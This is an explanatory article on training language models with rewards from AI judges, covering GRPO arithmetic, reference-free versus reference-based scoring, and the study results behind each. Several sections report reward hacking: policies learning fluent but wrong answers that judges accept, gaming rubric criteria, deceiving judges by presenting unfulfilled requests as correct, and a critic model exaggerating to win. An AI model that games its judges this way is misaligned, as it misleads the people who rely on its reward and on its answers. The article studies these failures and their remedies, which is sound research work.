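# Rewards from AI judges: scoring a model's output alone or against a reference

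## How a judge's verdict becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model writes outputs, receives a numerical reward for each one, and is adjusted to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, or sometimes the actor. For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward by running the policy's code against test cases or comparing the last line of a calculation with the known result. No such program exists for much of what people ask of language models, so developers use a second language model, the judge, to do the scoring. The judge reads the policy's output and returns a verdict, which the training software converts into a reward.

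The judge may read only the task and the output. The developer can also give it a reference to compare the output with, such as a known answer, a human reply or another model's response. What the judge reads and the question it must answer determine which outputs the training reinforces.

### Where programs stop and judges start

Researchers tend to prefer checking answers with a program when they can. Wolfe's overview of the field, *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning models to program-checked rewards, because a fixed rule is hard to exploit and so allows long training runs. But a task can need changing before a rule can check it. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua, used a language model to rewrite math questions so that every answer was an integer, to avoid errors in parsing the answers. Where the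 original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c.

That kind of rewriting doesn't help with a summary or a piece of advice. A program can fail to check an answer for two reasons. Sometimes a right answer exists but its wording varies ("0.5", "half the time", "one in two"), so something has to read it. Sometimes there is no single right answer, as in most ordinary instruction following. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that judges have typically worked without a reference on such tasks, while program checks compare against a gold answer. The paper proposes giving the judge a reference too, so that the judge can act as a "soft" verifier.

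A judge makes mistakes that a rule does not. The most dangerous for training is the false positive, a bad or wrong output that the judge accepts. A false positive in a one-off evaluation is a single wrong mark, but in training it is rewarded, so the policy produces more outputs like it, and those are rewarded too. This is called reward hacking, which means the reward goes up without the policy getting better at the task. Judges also have position bias, a tendency to favour a text because of where it appears in the prompt, which matters when a judge compares two texts. Shi and colleagues deal with it by running each comparison twice with the order swapped and averaging the judge's accuracy over the two passes.

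### One training step

Most work on judge rewards uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. For each prompt, the policy samples several outputs and the judge scores them. *DeepSeekMath* samples 64 outputs per prompt and *DAPO* samples 16, but the number is often only four when each verdict requires a call to a large judge.

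There are several ways to convert a verdict into a number. The simplest appears in a baseline from *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026), where the judge is a frozen copy of the policy. It reads the question, any accompanying evidence and one proposed response, and says whether the response is correct. A "Yes" that the software can parse becomes 1 and everything else becomes 0, so a garbled verdict counts as a rejection. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes the same idea applied to a checklist, where the judge answers True or False to one criterion and a True gives a reward equal to that criterion's weight. Other designs produce graded rewards by asking the judge for a score between 0 and 1, or by using the probability it assigns to the favourable label instead of its written answer.

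The software now compares each reward with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the group's rewards spread. Suppose the judge accepts one output of four, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from it are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times, which average 0.1875, and the square root of that is 0.433. The accepted output therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each rejected output gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (Software that divides by three instead of four when averaging the squares gets 1.5 and −0.5.)

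The last part of the step updates the policy. Every token in an output gets that output's advantage, and the update makes tokens more probable if their advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Clipping limits how much a single update can change any token's probability, and many set-ups add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Older methods needed a second trained network, comparable in size to the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect from an output. GRPO uses the group mean instead, so it needs less compute and memory.

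Under this formula, adding ten to every reward in the group, or doubling them all, leaves the advantages unchanged. This means a lenient judge and a harsh one train the policy identically, provided that they space the outputs in the same proportions and the judge's reward is the only one used. The reward for some kind of output therefore matters only relative to the rewards for the other outputs to the same prompt.

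An output's advantage also depends on the other outputs in its group. If the judge accepts three of four, each accepted output gets an advantage of 0.58, a third of what the lone accepted output got above. A false positive therefore has the most effect on hard prompts, where nearly everything else in the group fails, and Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, did see policies exploit their judges only on hard prompts. Dividing by the standard deviation adds to the effect. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division favours prompts on which the outputs nearly all succeed or nearly all fail. Some researchers drop it for that reason, but doing so gives less weight to prompts on which a few outputs have finally succeeded.

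### When every output gets the same reward

If all four rewards are 1, each equals the mean, so the numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and *DSPO* (2025) describes the resulting advantage as "zero or undefined". Implementations commonly add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantage zero. The same holds if all four rewards are 0, or all are 0.7. If the judge gives every output in the group the same reward, the policy learns nothing from the prompt, even if the outputs differ greatly in quality.

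Groups with no spread in their rewards are common. In one run of *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to assess image quality, they made up 3,282 of 20,832 groups, or 15.75%. In the mathematics run of *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), 60.7% of groups were all correct or all wrong. *DAPO* introduced the usual remedy, which is to discard such groups and keep sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. *MR-IQA-2* got slightly better results with this method but went back to plain GRPO because it needed 1.87 times as many samples and about 40% more training time.

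How finely a judge scores outputs matters a good deal here. Suppose a yes/no judge accepts nine outputs in ten, independently. Then 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of groups of four contain only acceptances and provide no training signal. Finer scores break some of those ties. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) proposes measuring ties directly for any judge, using the share of groups in which all rewards are equal and the share of tied pairs within a group. A group of eight with rewards 0.8 (six times), 0.6 and 0 has 15 ties among its 28 pairs, but it still provides a signal, nearly all of which pushes the policy away from the worst output.

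### Two formulas and four designs

An actor-only reward has the form R(task, output), and a reference-conditioned reward has the form R(task, reference, output). *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two formulas. One way to tell them apart is to imagine swapping the reference for another text while leaving the output alone. Apart from noise in the judge, only the reference-conditioned reward can change.

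Some rewards that seem to score the output alone still depend on a reference. In Rubrics as Rewards, a model drafts a checklist from an ideal answer, and the judge then scores the output against the checklist. The judge may never see the ideal answer, but the reward still depends on it, because a different ideal answer would have produced a different checklist.

A designer who uses a reference still has to decide what to ask the judge about it. Three questions are common, so there are four designs including the actor-only reward.

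| Design | What the judge sees | What it is asked | What earns the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-only reward | Task and output | How good, or how correct, is this output? | The output that looks best on its own |
| Agreement reward | Task, reference and output | Does the output say the same as the reference? | An output equivalent to the reference |
| Win reward | Task, reference and output, usually unlabelled | Which of the two is better? | An output that the judge prefers to the reference |
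| Indistinguishability reward | Task and output, usually with the reference beside it, unlabelled | Which text came from the reference's source? | An output that the judge attributes to that source |

The choice of row depends on more than the data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained models to write what a particular person would have said next in a chat or a Reddit thread. From one real human reply per context, they built both an agreement reward, for conveying the same content as the person's reply, and an indistinguishability reward, for passing as the person. For the indistinguishability reward, the judge saw the real reply and the policy's output in random order and rated on a scale from 1 to 7 which one the human had written.

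*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) removes the reference text. Its judge, a stronger model, sees only the question and the output, and must decide whether it wrote the output itself. Formally, this reward is R(task, output), but it still belongs in the last row of the table because the model is rewarded for being mistaken for a source. The experiment also includes an actor-only reward, for which the same judge uses the same material to assess whether the output is correct, so the two rewards differ only in what the judge is asked.

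A win reward can also use the policy's other outputs for the same prompt as the reference, instead of an outside text. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes a baseline in which the judge compares every pair of outputs for a prompt, and each output's reward is its share of wins.

Some real judge prompts fit partly in each of two rows. In the better of the two prompts that Shi and colleagues tested, the judge picks which of two outputs follows the instruction better, using a reference as an example of success and to check facts. The judge must also penalize content that goes beyond the reference, so the verdict depends on quality but also a good deal on agreement with the reference.

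### One prompt through all four

For example, somebody on a gardening forum asks why their basil has yellow leaves and soggy soil. The reference is a reply from a regular: "too much water. let it dry out and check the pot drains". The policy samples four outputs.

- A: "You are probably overwatering. Let the soil dry out and make sure the pot has drainage."
- B: The same advice as A, plus instructions to inspect the roots, trim any that have gone brown and soft, and repot.
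- C: "yeah you're drowning it lol. skip a week"
- D: "Yellow leaves mean the plant is hungry. Feed it twice a week."

A and B are sound, C is correct but lacks detail, and D is wrong. The rewards below are invented, but they are roughly what each question would tend to produce. The advantages in brackets are calculated from them with the GRPO formula. The win reward is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

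| Design | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-only reward | 0.8 (+0.73) | 0.9 (+1.10) | 0.5 (−0.37) | 0.2 (−1.46) |
| Agreement reward | 1.0 (+1.24) | 0.7 (+0.41) | 0.5 (−0.14) | 0.0 (−1.51) |
| Win reward | 0.5 (+0.30) | 1.0 (+1.51) | 0.0 (−0.90) | 0.0 (−0.90) |
| Indistinguishability reward | 0.3 (−0.15) | 0.1 (−0.76) | 0.9 (+1.68) | 0.1 (−0.76) |

The agreement reward pushes hardest towards A, and B scores somewhat lower because it says more than the regular did. The win reward pushes towards B, but it treats a thin correct reply the same as a wrong one, since both lose to the reference. Under the indistinguishability reward, C scores far higher than the others because it sounds like the forum, and the most helpful output gets the same negative push as the false one. The actor-only row looks the most sensible of the four, but it depends on the judge knowing about basil, since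 a judge that found D plausible would have no reference to check it against.

The table leaves out the extremes. An empty or nearly empty output could receive almost any score, depending on the judge's prompt. An exact copy of the reference would receive full marks if the judge scores agreement with the reference, but perhaps only a tie if the judge compares the two.

### Three kinds of reference

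Whether any of these rows is a mistake depends on what the forum reply was supposed to be. A reference may be the only correct answer, as with the integer at the end of a *DAPO* problem. In that case, no output can be more correct than one that matches the reference.

The reference may instead be one good answer among many. Wang and colleagues treat human replies this way, because the same person in the same conversation could have said many other things and the dataset records only one. Disagreement with such a reference is weak evidence of a fault, and a reward for agreement will mark down good outputs for being different. *When Rubrics Fail* (Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues, 2026), which trains an image model to show a person wearing a chosen garment, argues that a task should do without a reference when many outputs are valid, quality amounts to the absence of errors, and a judge can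 find and list those errors. For such tasks, criteria drawn from a single example are either too vague to be useful or so specific that they penalize equally good alternatives.

Finally, a reference may be a baseline to improve on, such as a response from last year's model or a hurried support agent. If the reward is highest when the policy's output agrees with that baseline, the policy learns to reproduce the baseline's weaknesses along with its strengths.

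The same text can be a different kind of reference depending on what the developer is building. For a simulated forum user, the regular's basil reply is one of many things a regular might have written, and C is the best output of the four. For a gardening assistant, the reply is a baseline, and B should win. In either case, its diagnosis of too much water is close to the only correct answer on the facts given. The right design may well depend on which use the developer has in mind, and a single reference can call for different treatment of its facts, its coverage and its style.

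## Scoring the output alone

A developer can use an actor-only reward on any prompt, because the judge needs only the task and the policy's output. Nobody has written a reference answer for much of what people want from language models. Examples in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), include summaries of long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between subjective values. An expert could write references for some of these tasks, but the developer would need a new one for every prompt.

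### What the developer gains

Without a reference, the policy doesn't have to match someone else's answer. In the basil example, an actor-only judge has no basis for marking down reply B for saying more than the regular did. If the regular had been wrong about the watering, an agreement reward would have taught the policy the same mistake, but an actor-only judge with some knowledge of plants could still have rewarded a correct diagnosis.

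Scoring one text at a time also removes position bias between two texts, but the order of the answer options can still bias the judge. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) note that a judge choosing between "correct" and "incorrect" is sensitive to the order in which the prompt lists them, so they ask in both orders and average the answers. Single-output scoring also requires fewer verdicts. A group of eight outputs needs eight, while comparing every pair takes 28.

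The best evidence for training this way comes from mathematics, where researchers can hide the answer key from the judge and use it afterwards to see what the policy learned. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with a version of GRPO and changed only the reward between runs. One run used the answer key, another used the probability of "correct" according to a judge without the key, and a third used random rewards. After 100 steps, accuracy on the MATH500 test had risen from 72.2% to 76.8% with the judge and to 76.9% with the key. The random reward added 0.65 points, which is within the noise.

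That is close to a tie, although the uncertainty on the difference runs from 1.8 points in favour of the key to 1.5 points in favour of the judge. The set-up also favoured the judge, which had about fifteen times as many parameters as the policy and came from the company where Agnihotri and Kapoor work. They calibrated it beforehand on 1,024 answers labelled right or wrong, so that outputs it scored at 80% would be correct about 80% of the time. The judge also had a specially trained output layer that returns a probability directly. With that layer, its error in estimating its own reliability was about half that of an ordinary judge built on the same model and calibrated the same way. It is less clear that this produced a better policy, because Agnihotri and Kapoor rate the hypothesis covering that comparison as only partly supported.

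When trained only on problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge-trained policy reached 74.1% and the key-trained policy reached 75.3%. The difference was again within the noise, but the judge had become overconfident. It gave outputs on these problems an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct.

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, tested both kinds of reward with one training method. They first trained a judge to reason before scoring, using outputs sampled from the policy and labels from a stronger model or an answer checker. The judge then supplied the rewards, with a reference in some runs and without one in others. In both settings, a Qwen3-1.7B policy trained with a 32-billion-parameter judge improved more than one trained with a rule-based answer check or a conventional reward model,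 which gives a score without reasoning. The gains were largest on problems whose answers are hard to check.

Aggarwal and colleagues found that the method needs a judge that is clearly stronger than the policy and trained on the policy's own outputs. So a strong judge can improve a weaker policy without access to references. But in both of these studies someone had labelled answers while building the judge, so the work still depended on references at an earlier stage.

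### A score, a checklist or a count of errors

The simplest actor-only judge gives one number for overall quality. The judge in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scores each output with an integer from 0 to 9. The training reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each. If the judge gives 6 and 7 equal probability, for example, the reward is 6.5. This averaging means fewer outputs tie. For tasks with right answers, the judge can assess correctness instead of quality, as in Agnihotri and Kapoor's work and the actor-only baseline in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal*.

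A rubric splits the judgement into a checklist. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give each criterion a weight, which is positive for something the output should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge decides whether each criterion holds, and then

reward = (weights of desired criteria met + weights of undesired criteria avoided) / total of all weights

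with minus signs dropped. Suppose the basil rubric gives 5 points for naming overwatering, 3 for letting the soil dry and 2 for mentioning drainage, with −2 for recommending fertilizer. The total is 12. Reply C, which says to skip a week, earns 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 and a reward of 0.83. Reply D recommends feeding the plant and earns 0. Replies A and B both earn 1, because B's advice about inspecting the roots isn't on the list.

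A developer can inspect and change a rubric more easily than a judge's overall impression. But the policy gets no reward for a good quality that the rubric's writer forgot to include. To keep the reward actor-only, the writer must also choose the criteria without an ideal answer, which may make them vague.

The third variant counts what is wrong with the output. Ikezogwo and colleagues developed it for their garment pictures, a task known as virtual try-on, where cloth can drape in many acceptable ways but a sleeve of the wrong length is plainly an error. Their judge scores five aspects of each picture, such as the garment's colour and pattern, its fit, and whether the person's face is unchanged. More errors mean a lower score on that aspect, and a catastrophic one, such as the wrong type of garment, takes the score close to zero. (An output that attempts nothing also contains few errors,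 so the method needs some care outside a task like this one.)

Asking the judge to list the errors in a picture and then counting them worked badly because the lists varied too much. A judge could find no errors in one picture and seventeen in a nearly identical one. Ikezogwo and colleagues got steadier training by telling the judge to count internally and report only the scores. They then rescaled the scores within each group to reduce the influence of any one extreme score.

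They compared this error-counting reward with a rubric and with a single quality score, using the same judge model for all three. On garments photographed lying flat, the untrained model averaged 6.02 errors per picture. Training reduced this to 5.60 with the rubric, 5.37 with the single score and 5.31 with error counting. On garments photographed on another person, the untrained model averaged 5.49 errors. Training with the rubric raised this slightly to 5.53, while error counting reduced it to 5.20.

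These results are stronger evidence against rubrics written without an ideal answer than for error counting, which barely beat the single score on flat garments. The main measure was also an AI judge's count of errors. A small human study supported this measure, with the count matching people's favourite in 60% of 25 sets of pictures, against 30% for the other two methods. But the people ranked pictures from the untrained model, so nobody has yet shown that they prefer pictures from a model trained on error counts.

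### Plausible but wrong

The main objection to all three variants is that a judge without a reference can only reward what looks right to it. This matters little for faults that are easy to see, such as a garbled sentence or a missing sleeve. But a wrong calculation can look right, and training will then push the policy towards such answers.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested scoring without a reference on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The model Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each question and judged them without the answer key. Zhou trained it with direct preference optimization, which makes the accepted answer in a pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. After two rounds of 128 questions each, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20.

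The judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. The new wrong answers were tidy, shorter on average than the old ones, and contained arithmetic mistakes. In a control run, Zhou kept the algorithm and the data but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's pass rate didn't inflate, so the inflation came from the judge's reward, not the training method.

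Zhou showed the policy's wrong answers to models that had played no part in the training. These models also accepted some of the answers, so the policy had learned more than the quirks of one judge. The table gives the share each model accepted in the least inflated of three runs.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
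| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 44% | 55% |

Unrelated judges tend to accept the same wrong answers, so requiring three of them to agree catches fewer errors than it would if they made mistakes independently. When Zhou used the unanimous verdict as the training reward, the share of wrong answers the three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. For a fourth judge that had no role in the reward, it rose from 56% to 85%.

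How large can the gap between pass rate and accuracy become? An output passes either because it is right and the judge accepts it or because it is wrong and the judge accepts it anyway. Subtracting the accuracy from the pass rate gives

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate − accuracy × false negative rate

where the false negative rate is the share of right answers that the judge rejects. The false positive rate can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy. In Zhou's main experiment, that ceiling was 0.79 and the gap reached 0.74. The ceiling itself is only arithmetic, since no judge can pass more than all of the outputs. What the experiment adds is that two short rounds of training took the policy nearly all the way there.

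The ceiling also explains why the main result doesn't apply to every kind of training. Qwen3-4B can do most grade-school math, but its accuracy was only 0.20 because Zhou required a fixed answer format and switched off the model's reasoning mode. That left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. When the models could reason at length, accuracy was between 0.76 and 0.88, and the gap shrank to between 0.09 and 0.13. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions where 89% of the model's answers were already truthful, the judge passed slightly fewer answers than were true.

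So this kind of hacking poses little risk on problems the policy can already solve, but training is meant for problems it can't yet solve. With normal reasoning and no judge training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 30% of recent programming problems, and its own verdicts overstated that rate by 27 points. Picking the attempt the judge rated highest out of 16 widened the gap to 59 points, while the share of working programs hardly changed. This fits with Lyu and colleagues' finding that policies exploit their judges on hard prompts, and with the overconfidence that Agnihotri and Kapoor found on hard problems. The outcome also varies between runs. When Zhou repeated the math experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, only three of five runs showed the inflation.

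### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's explanation is that the judge is "anchored" to the answer it is shown and tends to agree if the number is plausible. When told to recompute the answer and reject when unsure, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing reduced that to 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was still visible in the prompt. In a stricter version, the judge solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer, and the software accepts the output only if the two answers match. This version accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

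This "de-anchored" judge works because a judge that reaches its answer independently can pass a wrong output only when it makes the same mistake. Its false positive rate therefore can't be higher than its own error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of them when it worked alone, so the limit is 7%. Under the recompute instruction, the false positive rate was 72%, about ten times that limit, so the judge can't have been working independently, whatever its written reasoning looked like.

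Zhou then used the stricter version as the training reward, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This stopped the policy from learning to fool the judge, but in this set-up the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

The method also requires a judge that can solve the task. On the programming problems, committing to an answer first helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter one worse, because most of the smaller model's own solutions were wrong. The judge's answer serves as the reference, in place of one supplied by a developer, and the comparison needs a final answer that software can match. This is hard to do for a eulogy, where the judge's version would be only one of many that might work.

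### When the policy learns the rubric

A rubric might seem to help when the judge has no answer to commit to, because it replaces one broad impression with several narrow questions. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on medical and scientific questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO under two judges, the weaker GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, and had three frontier models check the same criteria during evaluation. Every 25 steps, they measured what share of the training judge's newly credited criteria, by weight, all three frontier models rejected.

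| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | between 15% and 21%, no upward trend | between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, most of the policy's apparent gain under the weak judge was false credit. An ordinary accuracy test would have shown little sign of this problem, because false positives made up only about 10% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on the untrained model's medical answers. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other policy was still improving at the end.

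The judges sometimes accepted an output that met only one of a criterion's two requirements, credited a claim that the output had only hinted at, or accepted an output that only matched the right general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions, which suggests that a better judge makes the same kinds of mistakes less often.

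Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became under the policy when the rubric was removed. This difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, at about the time the three checkers stopped detecting improvement, even though the training reward kept rising.

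Even a reliable judge can only apply the rubric it has. When the policy was trained with the stronger judge, frontier models that used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while frontier models asked for an overall verdict preferred the model before training. The policy's answers had become more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less factually correct, relevant and concise. Mahmoud and colleagues show only a correlation between these changes, but one would expect this outcome from a rubric that mostly lists things to include.

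In real training it is hard to tell which weakness of a judge the policy has found. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted a known one. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the rubric score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a particular tone, and tracked the score without the bonus separately. In six of eight runs, the total kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. The other two showed no hacking, probably because the untrained policy almost never produced the feature on those prompts and so never discovered that it increased the reward. Policies found a bias sooner when it overlapped with good answers, and how fast they then exploited it depended on how complex the behaviour was. Because the bonus was large and deliberate, the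 six-in-eight rate is a poor guide to how often hacking happens in practice.

### Judges that reason before they score

One possible remedy for weak judges is to let them think longer. Liu and colleagues trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate the scores of GPT-OSS-120B, which they treated as the standard. Some of these judges scored immediately, while the others also learned from the large model's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The researchers then used each judge to train policies with GRPO on general instructions for up to 1,200 steps, and GPT-OSS-120B scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

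Policies trained by judges that didn't reason showed the usual pattern of reward hacking, in which the training judge's scores rose but GPT-OSS-120B's scores eventually fell. Giving those judges rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B didn't solve the problem. Policies trained by reasoning judges scored very highly with both their training judge and GPT-OSS-120B. After fine-tuning, the two kinds of judge had agreed with GPT-OSS-120B about equally well on a fixed test set, so a developer could not have used that test to tell which kind was safe to train on.

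But when Liu and colleagues read the high-scoring outputs, they found that the policies had learned a systematic way to deceive judges. The outputs didn't do what the user had asked and presented this failure as the correct response. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 is the usual judge. It ranked above several far more capable models.

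This happened even though the judge's prompt included a rule against outputs designed to win high scores. Zhou's experiment had an answer key that exposed the inflated verdicts, but here the judge that defined success was also deceived, and people noticed only by reading the outputs. Reasoning made the judges harder to fool, but the policies learned a deception good enough to work on stronger judges. Reasoning also takes a lot of compute, and Liu and colleagues gave the reasoning judges as much hardware as the policy's own training.

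### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind had the judge read a critic's argument alongside the policy's solution. The policy solves a math problem, and the critic, which sees the problem and the visible solution, argues that the answer is wrong. The judge then decides whether the answer is correct. The method uses no reference, so this is still an actor-only reward. The judge votes eight times, and if six votes favour the policy, its reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The same model plays both roles and learns from both. After training, the developers keep only the first answer and discard the critic.

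The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the validation problems. Making such a judge solve each problem before scoring would give weak protection, because it would be wrong at least a third of the time, and probably more often on problems the policy also gets wrong. The comparison therefore covers the situation where the policy has become more capable than its judge and Zhou's remedy begins to fail.

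| Training | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Policy alone, scored by the judge | 72.6% |
| Policy with a critic, scored by the judge | 74.7% |
| Policy alone, scored by the answer key | 77.3% |

The critic added 2.1 of a possible 4.7 points, about 45% of the gap. Its effect after accuracy peaked may matter more, because a developer without an answer key can't see the peak and so doesn't know when to stop. When the policy trained alone, the judge's reward kept rising after the peak while accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became a steadily worse guide to which answers were right. With the critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak. The training with a critic used a learning rate four times lower, which might delay hacking by itself, though it would not obviously produce a higher peak.

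In early experiments without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every prompt, whether or not the solution was right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy collapsed in such runs. Kenton and colleagues stabilized training by penalizing critiques over a length limit, which they set between 50 and 150 words. They also describe concurrent experiments by another group in which the critic's hacking got worse as training went on, even as the policy's accuracy rose.

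Even short critiques were sometimes dishonest. The critic pointed out real mistakes, but it also wrote in capitals and bold type and insisted that the judge had to rule against a catastrophic flaw. Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate a critic that exaggerates, or even lies, as long as the policy's answers improve. But they worry that a word limit strict enough to stop the hacking may also leave too little room to explain a subtle error, so the judge will miss it.

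## Scoring agreement with a reference answer

An actor-only judge has to work out the right answer before it can recognize one. With an agreement reward, the judge is given a reference answer and only has to decide whether the output means the same thing. Recognizing that "a half" and "0.5" are the same number takes less skill than solving the probability problem behind them, so a modest judge can check a policy that is better at the task than the judge is. The policy also can't change the reference, so a fluent wrong answer that might persuade an unaided judge still won't match it.

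*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a reference answer helps an AI judge. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each, and the researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a public benchmark. Six language models answered all 200. Human experts marked each answer right or wrong, counting any answer with a mistake as wrong. Five of the six models then judged the same answers with no reference, with an answer the judge had written itself, or with a human-written answer.

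The table shows how well each judge agreed with the experts when it marked one answer at a time. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Questions it could answer: no reference | Human reference | Questions it couldn't answer: no reference | Own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
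| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

On questions they couldn't answer, the judges did little better than chance without a reference, and providing a human answer accounted for most of the improvement. A small judge with a human reference could even outperform a much larger judge without one. Having the judge write its own answer first, which resembles Zhou's remedy, didn't reliably help on these questions. Agreement rose for two judges and fell slightly for three, and most of those changes are within the margin of error.

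These figures describe one-off marking, where no model is learning to fool the judge. The closest evidence from training so far is Zhou's control run, in which scoring answers by whether they matched the answer key did not inflate scores.

### From exact matching to equivalence

The agreement reward that takes the least compute is a program that compares two strings, or parses two mathematical expressions and checks that they are equal. It fails when a correct answer is written in an unexpected form, which is why *DAPO* rewrote its questions to have integer answers. An AI judge can decide whether the output's final answer is equivalent to the reference without the questions being rewritten.

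Yan and colleagues built VerifyBench to measure how often such decisions are right. They collected reasoning problems with known answers from 41 sources, had 22 models attempt them, and kept only outputs that at least two people had checked. The benchmark has 1,000 questions, whose answers are divided equally among numbers, algebraic expressions, multiple-choice selections and short pieces of text. Each question comes with one correct and one incorrect output, so guessing scores 50%.

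A second set, VerifyBench-Hard, contains 1,000 outputs on which five strong judges split three to two. The table gives the percentage of outputs that each checker marked correctly. The models in the last two rows were trained specifically to compare answers.

| Checker | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text | Average | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify (a program) | 85.6 | 75.6 | 55.0 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 76.0 |
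| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 90.2 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 93.2 | 72.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.0 | 94.8 | 99.2 | 91.4 | 95.9 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 94.0 | 99.0 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.2 | 81.0 | 80.6 | 79.6 | 81.1 | 51.5 |
| xVerify-0.5B | 79.6 | 74.4 | 88.8 | 87.2 | 82.5 | 78.1 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 94.2 | 89.8 | 96.8 | 89.4 | 92.6 | 87.9 |

The program does reasonably well on numbers but hardly better than guessing on text, while GPT-4o exceeds 90% on all four types. Specialized training especially helps small models. The half-billion-parameter xVerify scores slightly higher than Qwen3-1.7B on the ordinary set and much higher on the hard one.

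People judged 709 of the 1,000 outputs in the hard set to be wrong, so a checker that rejected everything would score 70.9%, close to GPT-4o's score. Yan and colleagues selected the outputs using five judges, including Qwen3-32B. Because of how they did this, at most three of the five can be right about any output, so the five judges' average score can't go much above 60%. The hard set is therefore better for comparing other checkers than for estimating how often these five fail in ordinary use.

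Yan and colleagues report that, when they built the set, larger models were more likely to accept wrong answers as correct, which is why most outputs in the set are wrong. A checker with 95% accuracy can still harm training if most of its errors are false positives.

VerifyBench leaves out proofs and open-ended questions. Each question has only one correct answer, though the wording can vary, so a response that matches the reference clearly deserves full credit. This is less clear when the task is to write a travel blog or a cover letter.

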